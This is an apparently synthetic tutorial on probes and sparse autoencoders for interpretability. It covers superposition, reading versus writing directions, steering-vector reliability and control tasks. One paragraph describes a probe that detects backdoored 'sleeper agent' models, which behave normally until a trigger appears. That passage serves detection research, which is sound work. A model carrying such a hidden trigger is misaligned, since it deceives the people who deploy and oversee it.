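# Finding Features with Probes and Sparse Autoencoders: Faithfulness and Reproducibility

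## Why does finding a feature often require a module outside the network?

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a few dozen layers, and outputs a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training sets the weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic, but no engineer decides what the intermediate numbers should mean. Interpretability research tries to find out what they mean, for example by looking for a quantity inside the model that tracks whether the text is in French or whether the subject of the sentence is plural.

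Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two standard tools for finding features. Both are small models that a researcher fits to the numbers inside a network after the network has finished training. A probe learns to predict a property that the researcher has named and labelled beforehand. An SAE works without labels and rebuilds the network's internal numbers from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Such tools are necessary because a network can spread a concept over many units. Geoffrey Hinton and others described this in 1986, before either tool existed, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters.

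Finding a feature often requires a second model because the numbers inside the network are usually not the quantities one wants, even though whoever runs the network can print all of them.

### Neurons and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network produces at one place, for one input position. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has several natural places to take one. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. A network has a large but finite number of neurons. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 239,616 in its MLPs, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

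A direction is a unit vector in activation space, with one weight per neuron. An activation's value along a direction is the sum of each neuron's value times its weight. A direction is basis-aligned if it coincides with a single neuron, meaning that one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and non-basis-aligned otherwise.

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. Features would be easy to find if each had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier with one neuron for the colour red, another for left-facing curves and another for dog snouts. Some neurons in real vision models come close to this. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. No sensible label fits a neuron that fires on capitalised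 words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

Two neurons are enough to see how this can happen. Call their values $a_1$ and $a_2$, and suppose that the network represents two features with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$. It writes the first along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6), so that

$$a_1 = 0.6 f_1 - 0.8 f_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.8 f_1 + 0.6 f_2.$$

Both neurons respond to both features. With $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$, the activation is (0.4, 2.2), and neither number alone gives the strength of either feature. But the weighted sum $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ is 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, which equals $f_1$. This works for any strengths because the contributions of $f_2$ to the sum, $-0.48f_2$ and $+0.48f_2$, cancel. The sum $-0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2$ gives $f_2$ in the same way. The network has lost no information, and it has kept the features separate because their directions are at right angles.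 The neuron axes are simply rotated relative to those directions.

Only some parts of a network discourage such a rotation. In the residual stream, one could multiply every activation by an invertible matrix, adjust the weights that write to the stream to match, and multiply the weights that read from it by the inverse. The network would compute the same function with different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for places where the coordinates are special. The coordinates are special inside an MLP because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

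### More features than neurons

So far the number of features has equalled the number of neurons. Suppose now that the network has three features to store in the same two dimensions. The pigeonhole principle, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, already rules out a separate neuron for each, and there is no room for three mutually perpendicular directions either. The most even arrangement puts the directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ at 120 degrees to one another. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so reading the activation along the first direction gives

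$$f_1 - 0.5 f_2 - 0.5 f_3.$$

The readout picks up minus one half of each of the other features. Superposition means storing features along overlapping directions, as here, in a way that still lets a decoder recover them. The unwanted terms are called interference. Rearranging the directions can't remove the interference, because three directions in a plane always have a worst-case overlap of at least 0.5.

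*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through how this affects recovery, assuming that feature strengths are never negative. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the interference, and recovery is exact. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero. The activation is then identical to the activation when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

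Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, that is, rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed that this trade-off emerges during training, using small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features. However, these were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

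Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that it does carry over, though they are often cited as evidence. The rotated pair in the previous example also makes every neuron polysemantic, without any superposition, and Shi and colleagues allow for this by defining superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. The distinction matters for finding features because a weighted sum recovers each feature perfectly in the rotated case, whereas under superposition even the right direction may give a poor reading. For example, Shi and colleagues consider two independent features, each either present or absent, stored in a single dimension as $f_1 - f_2$. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are, while a decoder with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer.

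### Why one cannot simply search

The argument that this forces researchers outside the network comes in its clearest form from Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Their survey treats interpretability as a search for mediators, the intermediate quantities through which an input affects an output. To find them one needs interventions: change an activation during a run, and measure the change in the network's output. The standard measure is the indirect effect. Take an input $x$, a mediator $z$ that has the value $z_1$ when the network processes $x$ normally, some alternative value $z_2$, and a number $m$ that summarises the output. Then

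$$\mathrm{IE}(m; x; z, z_1, z_2) = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value directly. For the input "The parents", $m$ might be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The replacement value $z_2$ can come from a run on "The parent", be an average over many inputs, or be zero.

Neurons suit this procedure well because they form a finite list. One can intervene on each in turn and rank them by their indirect effect. This takes roughly one run of the network per neuron, which is slow, but it covers every neuron and doesn't require guessing in advance how the network does the task. Even sets of neurons can in principle be enumerated, although $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets.

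But suppose that the output of the two-neuron network above depends on the first feature alone, with $m = 3f_1$, which in terms of neurons is $1.8a_1 + 2.4a_2$. At $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$, the output is 6. Setting the first neuron to zero has an indirect effect of 0.72, and setting the second to zero has an effect of 5.28, so the second neuron appears to produce nearly all of the output. With the second feature off, the output is still 6, but the two effects become 2.16 and 3.84. Setting the second neuron to zero also disturbs the second feature, moving the readout of $f_2$ from 1 to −0.32 at the original strengths. Removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) instead has an indirect effect of exactly 6 in both cases and leaves $f_2$ unchanged.

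So the direction is the right thing to intervene on, but there are infinitely many directions, and researchers cannot test them all. Even a coarse grid, with ten candidate values for each of 1,000 coefficients, has $10^{1000}$ combinations. Mueller and colleagues write a direction as $\alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots + b$ and observe that the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not part of the network's computation graph, the full record of which operation feeds which. The coefficients must therefore come from outside the network, and in practice researchers find them by optimisation. They set up an external module, which is a separate set of parameters, and adjust it until it meets some target, such as predicting labels (a probe) or rebuilding activations (an SAE).

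Fitting a module outside the network adds a source of error. A neuron is the same whoever examines it, but a fitted direction depends on the data, the target, the settings, and the random numbers from which the fit started. Mueller and colleagues mention confounds due to stochastic optimisation, and add that one may have to repeat the fit whenever further training or editing changes the network. A surprising direction may reflect the network or the fit, and one cannot tell which from the direction alone.

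### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

The argument has two disputable premises, that neurons are the wrong units and that the right directions cannot be read directly from the network.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against the first. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that preserves verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B when every other unit is held at its average value. With a better method of scoring each neuron's importance, about 200 MLP neurons preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, as well as SAE units did. The result also depended on where they measured. Neurons inside the MLP, before its last matrix multiplication, gave sets about 100 times smaller than the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons form a privileged basis, which is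 consistent with the nonlinearity acting on the neurons but not on the output coordinates.

The second premise holds for an arbitrary direction, but some non-basis-aligned directions are already in the network. Every MLP neuron's input weights form a direction in the residual stream, and nobody has to fit an external module to find it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 published transcoders, which are external modules similar to SAEs that learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input. It looks for transcoder units whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. Such units are a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they typically account for around half or more of its total activity. To that extent, the transcoders had learned directions that the network's own neurons already provided.

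The rediscovery is not complete, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 bigrams, pairs of adjacent words. For each bigram, they picked the transcoder unit and the neuron that best detected it and looked at the text on which each fired most strongly. The transcoder unit fired on the right bigram in 75.6% of cases, the neuron in close to none. The neurons of these models therefore do not provide detectors for something that specific. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open whether the model itself represents the bigram or the transcoder merely learned to spot it.

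Researchers can also obtain a direction without fitting anything. The oldest way is to subtract one activation from another, such as the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, use the network's representation of the word "France" as the direction for that concept, then check whether it lines up with descriptions that never name the country. On four datasets, the word for a class matched descriptions of that class better than descriptions of the others in 86.0% to 97.6% of Llama 3 8B's attention heads. This method avoids the random start of an optimiser, but somebody must name the concept first, so it cannot find a feature that no one has thought of.

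Saurez and colleagues also argue that features must lie along fixed directions whenever a later linear step reads them out. This condition mattered in their own experiment, where they trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. The activations contained the answer, but no single direction gave access to it. Something similar may happen in language models. Mueller and colleagues point to evidence that some represent the days of the week as positions on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

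### Three senses of "faithful"

Once a module supplies the directions, we have to ask whether they are faithful to the network, but "faithful" has no settled meaning. Mueller and colleagues note that even within research on circuits (the subsets of units that carry out a task), some researchers use it to mean capturing everything the full model does, including its mistakes, while others count only the parts that help performance. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from "some decoder can detect it" up to "the account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to". For modules, it helps to distinguish three senses.

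Output faithfulness means that the network behaves the same when the module's reconstruction replaces the activation. It is a property of the module as a whole and is different from low reconstruction error. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the result with one fitted linear map. This method kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though it left substantially more of the variance unexplained. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently made little difference to the output.

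A direction is causally faithful if changing the activation along it changes the output as the direction's assigned meaning predicts. A module is structurally faithful if its directions are the units in which the network's own computation is organised. Structural faithfulness is the strongest kind of faithfulness and the hardest to test.

A module can have the first of these properties and lack the last. Take the two-neuron network again, with a module whose two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The module returns every activation exactly, so the output never changes and output faithfulness is perfect. Yet the network stores no feature along either direction. Suppose somebody labels the second direction "$f_1$" because it responds most strongly to that feature. Raising it by 1 raises $f_1$ by 0.8 and $f_2$ by 0.6. The output $m$ depends on $f_1$ alone, so an experimenter who watches only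 $m$ will see it rise as expected from the label and miss the change in $f_2$.

The true units of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data with known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in practice. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly the right dictionary size and sparsity. All four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent features. The fourth recovered 43%. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right units. It doesn't test output faithfulness, because there is no network behind the data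 whose output could change.

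## How does a supervised probe find a direction?

Fitting a probe to labelled activations is ordinary statistics, but the researcher must first make several choices. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to about 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word).

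### From a property to a fitted probe

The researcher first chooses a property and collects inputs with known labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) probed for four properties of a sentence: voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. The study generated its sentences from a grammar, a set of rules that fills templates with words, so every sentence came with correct labels. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and scientific. Ordinary text doesn't come with such labels, so people or another model must supply them, and their mistakes become part of what the probe learns.

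The next step is to run every input through the network, without changing its weights, and record the activation at one layer and one position. Mueller and colleagues used the middle layer, which is layer 3 in the very small language model Pythia-70M and layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B. If the label describes a whole sentence, a late position is usually better, because attention blocks can only bring in information from earlier words.

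This leaves a list of pairs, an activation $a_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each input, and the network plays no further part. A linear probe computes the score

$$w \cdot a + b,$$

where $w$ has one weight per neuron and $b$ shifts the threshold. Scaled to length 1, $w$ is the probe's direction. Some researchers use probes with hidden layers of their own, which can pick up more complicated relationships but don't yield a single direction.

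Finally, the researcher tests the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it. If the probe predicts the property well on these inputs, the property is decodable. Whether a score is good depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that this could be high or low. If 85% of the inputs have the same label, a probe can score 85 by always predicting that label, without using the activations. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding examples of the more common class until both classes were the same size. Another useful comparison is a probe trained on the same network with random weights, because probes can decode a surprising amount from that too.

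### Four ways to fit the weights

Suppose that $y_i$ is 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for inputs without it. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared error over the $n$ examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2.$$

Ridge regression minimises the same quantity plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights, also known as an L2 penalty. The researcher chooses its strength $\lambda$. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_i + b)})$, and minimises

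$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

which punishes confident mistakes heavily. The difference of class means requires no optimisation at all. One averages the activations with the property, averages those without it, and subtracts:

$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}.$$

These recipes are closely related. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. The least-squares weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1} d$, so least squares takes the difference of means $d$ and corrects it for the way the neurons vary together. The ridge weights are proportional to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The ridge penalty weakens the correction, and as $\lambda$ grows, the ridge direction approaches the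 difference of means. Logistic regression has no such formula, but if both classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, its direction also approaches $\Sigma^{-1} d$ when there is plenty of data and little penalty.

### An example in which the methods disagree

Take a two-neuron network whose activation is

$$a = f \cdot (1, 0) + g \cdot (0.6, 0.8).$$

The feature $f$ is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and the labels match $f$ exactly. The other feature, $g$, is −1 or 1 equally often and is independent of $f$. The four possible activations are (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) without the property, and (0.4, −0.8) and (1.6, 0.8) with it.

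The class means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction along which the network stores $f$. But this direction is a poor detector of $f$. The four activations have the values −0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.6 along it, and no threshold classifies more than three of them correctly. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the means, classifies only two correctly.

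Least squares does better by using the second neuron, which contains nothing but $0.8g$. That neuron measures the interference, so one can subtract the interference from the first neuron:

$$a_1 - 0.75 a_2 = (f + 0.6g) - 0.6g = f.$$

The weights (1, −0.75) recover $f$ perfectly, and logistic regression with a very small penalty gives nearly the same direction. This direction is about 37 degrees from the difference of means, (1, 0) (cosine 0.8). Ridge regression gives directions between the two, at 33 degrees from the difference of means with $\lambda = 0.1$, 16 degrees with $\lambda = 1$, and 3 degrees with $\lambda = 10$. The penalty therefore changes the probe's direction as well as limiting overfitting, and the choice of penalty matters again when someone uses the direction for an intervention.

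### Reading a feature and writing it

Both directions are correct, but they serve different purposes. The vector (1, 0) is the writing direction, which describes how the activation changes when $f$ changes. The vector (1, −0.75) is the reading direction, which contains the weights that recover $f$ from an activation. The two coincide when everything else that varies is independent of the feature and at right angles to its writing direction, as in the rotated pair of features described earlier.

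In this example, adding the reading direction given by the probe's weights can't change $f$ alone. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises $f$ by 1 and leaves $g$ unchanged. Adding the reading direction, scaled so that it also raises $f$ by 1, means adding (0.64, −0.48), which lowers $g$ by 0.6, even though the probe was built to ignore $g$.

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier because they also fit linear decoders to many noisy channels and then want to know where the signal comes from. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes extraction filters, which read a signal, from activation patterns, which describe how the signal shows up in the measurements. A filter can put large weights on channels that contain only noise and no weight on channels that contain the signal, so a surgeon deciding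 where to remove brain tissue must not go by the filter. Likewise, the second neuron in the example contains nothing of $f$ but receives a weight of −0.75.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert one into the other. For a single readout, one multiplies its weights by the covariance matrix and divides by the variance of the readout. In the example,

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

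and dividing by 0.25, the variance of $f$, gives the writing direction (1, 0). The conversion is now common in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it because a decoder's raw weights partly serve to cancel correlated noise. It isn't a way around the difference of means, however. If the probe reads the labels perfectly, the conversion returns exactly the difference of means, along with any bias in it.

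*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the same distinction to concept activation vectors, another name for probe directions. Its toy experiment places a concept along the horizontal axis and adds a random distractor. The activation pattern recovers the axis, but the classifier's weights deviate from it. Multiplying the horizontal coordinate by 1,000 makes the mismatch worse, because the concept then produces much larger changes along that coordinate while the corresponding logistic regression weight shrinks to compensate for the larger scale.

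None of this matters much for detection if the two classes lie far apart. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its makers took the difference between the model's mean activations on contrasting generic exchanges, such as a question about doing something dangerous answered "yes" or "no". They never showed the detector the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Given one triggered and one normal input, it ranked the triggered one higher over 99% of the time. Its makers attribute this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, high accuracy is weak evidence for any particular direction.

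### When another concept tracks the label

So far $g$ has been independent of the label. Suppose now that in the training data $g$ is 1 for 75% of the inputs with the property and for 25% of those without it, a correlation of 0.5. The average of $g$ is 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, so the difference of means becomes

$$(1, 0) + 1 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).$$

It has tilted by 27 degrees towards the direction of $g$. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the tilt, because it comes from the correlation and not from chance. In general, a correlation of $r$ adds $2r \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$.

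How often the two features occur together doesn't affect least squares, but only if the neurons are free of noise, so that $a_1 - 0.75a_2$ always equals $f$. The table also gives the least-squares weights after adding independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each neuron. All vectors are scaled to have a first entry of 1 for comparison and are calculated for unlimited data.

| Correlation of $f$ and $g$ | Difference of means | Least squares, no noise | Least squares, with noise |
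|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | (1, −0.65) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.50) | (1, −0.75) | (1, −0.44) |
| 0.9 | (1, 0.69) | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0.16) |

At a correlation of 0.9, the noisy probe no longer cancels $g$, and a unit of $g$ raises its score 0.73 times as much as a unit of $f$. Using $g$ helps the probe predict the label because $g$ is useful evidence when the neurons are noisy. The probe fails only on data where the correlation is absent.

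Mueller and colleagues ran this kind of test on real language models. They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1 in training sentences drawn from a pool of 382,884, without changing the language model. They then tested logistic-regression probes on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and measured the correlation between each probe's score and the true label over three training seeds. The probes' performance stayed roughly steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. With a different pair of concepts, past tense and passive voice, performance fell sharply starting at a training correlation of 0.9.

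Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other should be enough to separate the two. The noise-free column of the table shows this case, but their probes behaved more like the noisy column. Their measure is based on the probe's output, so it doesn't give the angle by which the direction turned. They also used artificial sentences that covered only four concepts. Still, the probes clearly outperformed the SAEs in the comparison, and they recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concept to look for. They also advise checking what else correlates with that concept, which is harder in ordinary text, where nobody controls the correlations.

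### What else moves the direction

The optimiser's random starting point matters little for the usual linear probe. The logistic loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, and the L2 penalty makes the minimum unique. Any optimiser that runs for long enough therefore reaches the same weights from any starting point. Barez and colleagues recommend checking probing results across both seeds and data splits. For a penalised linear probe, checking across data splits is much more informative than checking across seeds.

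Without the penalty, the guarantee fails if some direction separates the training classes perfectly. Larger weights then always lower the loss, so no best set of weights exists, and the result depends on when the optimiser stops. This is common because networks have many neurons and labelled datasets are often small.

The sample has a much larger effect. In the two-neuron example with $g$ independent of the label, 50 inputs per class give a chance difference between the two classes' averages of $g$ with a standard deviation of 0.2. A gap of that size tilts the difference of means by 8 to 10 degrees. With 5,000 inputs per class, the typical tilt is about 1 degree. A real activation can vary in thousands of directions, and chance differences along all of them add to the tilt.

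Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many pairs of examples are needed for a stable difference of means. Braun used this difference as a steering vector, which is a direction that one adds to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The data were 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour of an AI assistant, such as whether it would take 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week. Braun ran each question through Llama 2 7B Chat twice, once with each answer appended, and subtracted the activations of the 4,096 neurons at layer 13. Braun then compared the average difference over 500 pairs with averages over random subsets, drawing 25 subsets of each size. With 100 pairs, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 for most datasets, and with 150 it exceeded 0.95.

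These figures are somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If each pair's difference is a shared vector plus independent noise, a similarity of 0.95 on this test corresponds to only about 0.86 between directions computed from two separate draws of 150 pairs, or an angle of about 30 degrees.

A stable direction can also be unreliable for steering. With 250 pairs per vector and 500 test questions per dataset, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. This share was lower in datasets where the individual pair differences pointed the same way, and their average also settled faster. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation to some behaviours. That may be right, but a dataset whose questions test several different things under one label would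 produce the same pattern.

The wording of the prompts changed the direction even more than the sample did. Braun compared seven ways of eliciting the same behaviour, with or without instructions, worked examples and an appended answer. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. One reason is that a model computes something different when it is about to choose an answer than when it has just been given one. None of the seven steered consistently better than the others, so one behaviour can have several quite different directions that are about equally effective on average.

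Braun also fitted logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that finds the same direction as least squares when there are two classes. In datasets that were hard to steer, the two classes overlapped along the difference of means but hardly at all along the fitted directions. This looks like the two-neuron example on a large scale, but the evidence is weak because Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations used for the fit. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplane will separate 1,000 points in general position whatever their labels are, so held-out activations are needed to distinguish a real reading direction from an accident of the sample.

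The layer matters too, because each layer changes the residual stream. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the difference of means at different layers of Gemma-2-2B. Billa measured how much steering raised the probability of a chosen answer, divided by how much it disturbed 50 unrelated prompts. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at layer 24 and 0.094 at layer 13. In a small Llama model, however, Billa could steer refusals from the middle layers. A direction is therefore specific to its layer, and failure at one layer is only weak evidence of failure at others.

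The type of penalty can also determine whether a probe's direction aligns with a single neuron. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, pushes many of them to exactly zero. To build sparse probes, Mueller and colleagues fitted a probe with an L1 penalty, kept the $k$ neurons with the largest weights, and refitted on those alone with an L2 penalty. With $k = 1$, this procedure always gives a basis-aligned direction, however the network represents the feature.

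### The labels decide what a probe can find

Results also depend on whether the researcher has labelled the right property, as a well-known case involving the board game Othello shows. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. They probed its activations for the state of each of the 64 squares, labelled as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did well but linear probes did badly, so the network appeared to store the board in a form that no single direction could capture.

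In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by its colour. Linear probes trained on these labels worked well. The network predicts moves for both players, and describing the board relative to the current player lets it use the same rules on every turn.

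A little algebra explains why the original labels failed. For an occupied square, let $c$ be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let $p$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then $m = cp$ is 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the network stores $m$ along one direction and $p$ along another. The colour can still be recovered, since $c = mp$, and a nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication. But if all four combinations of $m$ and $p$ are equally common, every weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ has zero correlation with $c$. Least squares then gives both a weight of zero, and collecting more games does not help.

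The linear probes' poor result correctly showed that colour was not linearly decodable, but the board was linearly decodable with better labels. Those labels came from researchers thinking about how a network might play both sides, not from anything in the failed fit.

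## Does the network use the direction a probe finds?

A probe's accuracy depends only on the activations and the labels. Removing every layer after the probed one would not change the probe's score, so the score can't show whether those later layers use the property.

In the two-neuron network whose output is $m = 3f_1$, for example, a probe can read $f_2$ perfectly, but changing $f_2$ does not affect the output. Real networks can carry unused information too. Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Many properties can also be inferred from others. An activation that identifies the word "the" also reveals that the word is a determiner, even if no later layer uses grammatical information.

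Training doesn't reliably remove information that doesn't help with the task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on datasets where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they decode a person's response from brain measurements. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives two small examples in which a decoder's weights don't show which measurements cause the response. In the first, an unmeasured brain state causes the response and also affects measurement $X_1$, so $X_1$ helps the decoder and can get a large weight even though it isn't a cause. In the second, $X_2$ causes $X_1$, and $X_1$ causes the response.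 A decoder that already has $X_1$ gains nothing from $X_2$, so $X_2$ can get a weight of zero even though it is a cause.

### Control tasks

Before asking whether the network uses a direction, one has to check that the probe's accuracy reflects the activations, since a flexible probe with enough data might just memorise the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Words that share a tag have no grammatical connection, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real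 task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags alone would therefore favor the probe that fits random tags almost as well as real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

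Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave a slightly more accurate linear probe than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's probe was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help with both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

This explanation also shows a weakness in the method. The random tags depend only on word identity, which the activations contain, so good performance on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The study attributes the contradiction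 to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels.

A control task should therefore imitate whatever shortcut is available in the data. Belinkov notes that random word labels suit word-level properties and that it's less clear what to do for whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from the reasoning into another run will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which leaves position useless for telling the real labels apart. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. Their probability of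 ranking a successful activation above an unsuccessful one was higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe scored well by memorising, but it doesn't measure whether the network uses the feature. In the two-neuron network, a probe for $f_2$ would pass any control task even though the network doesn't use $f_2$.

### Removing a property with repeated projections

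To test use, one can remove the property from the activations, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a property with two values, it works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the property and scale its weights to a unit vector $w$.
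2. Replace each activation $a$ with $a - (w \cdot a)w$, which has no component along $w$.
3. Fit a new classifier to the changed activations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues allowed one percentage point.

A property with $k$ labels has one weight vector per label, so each round can remove up to $k$ directions.

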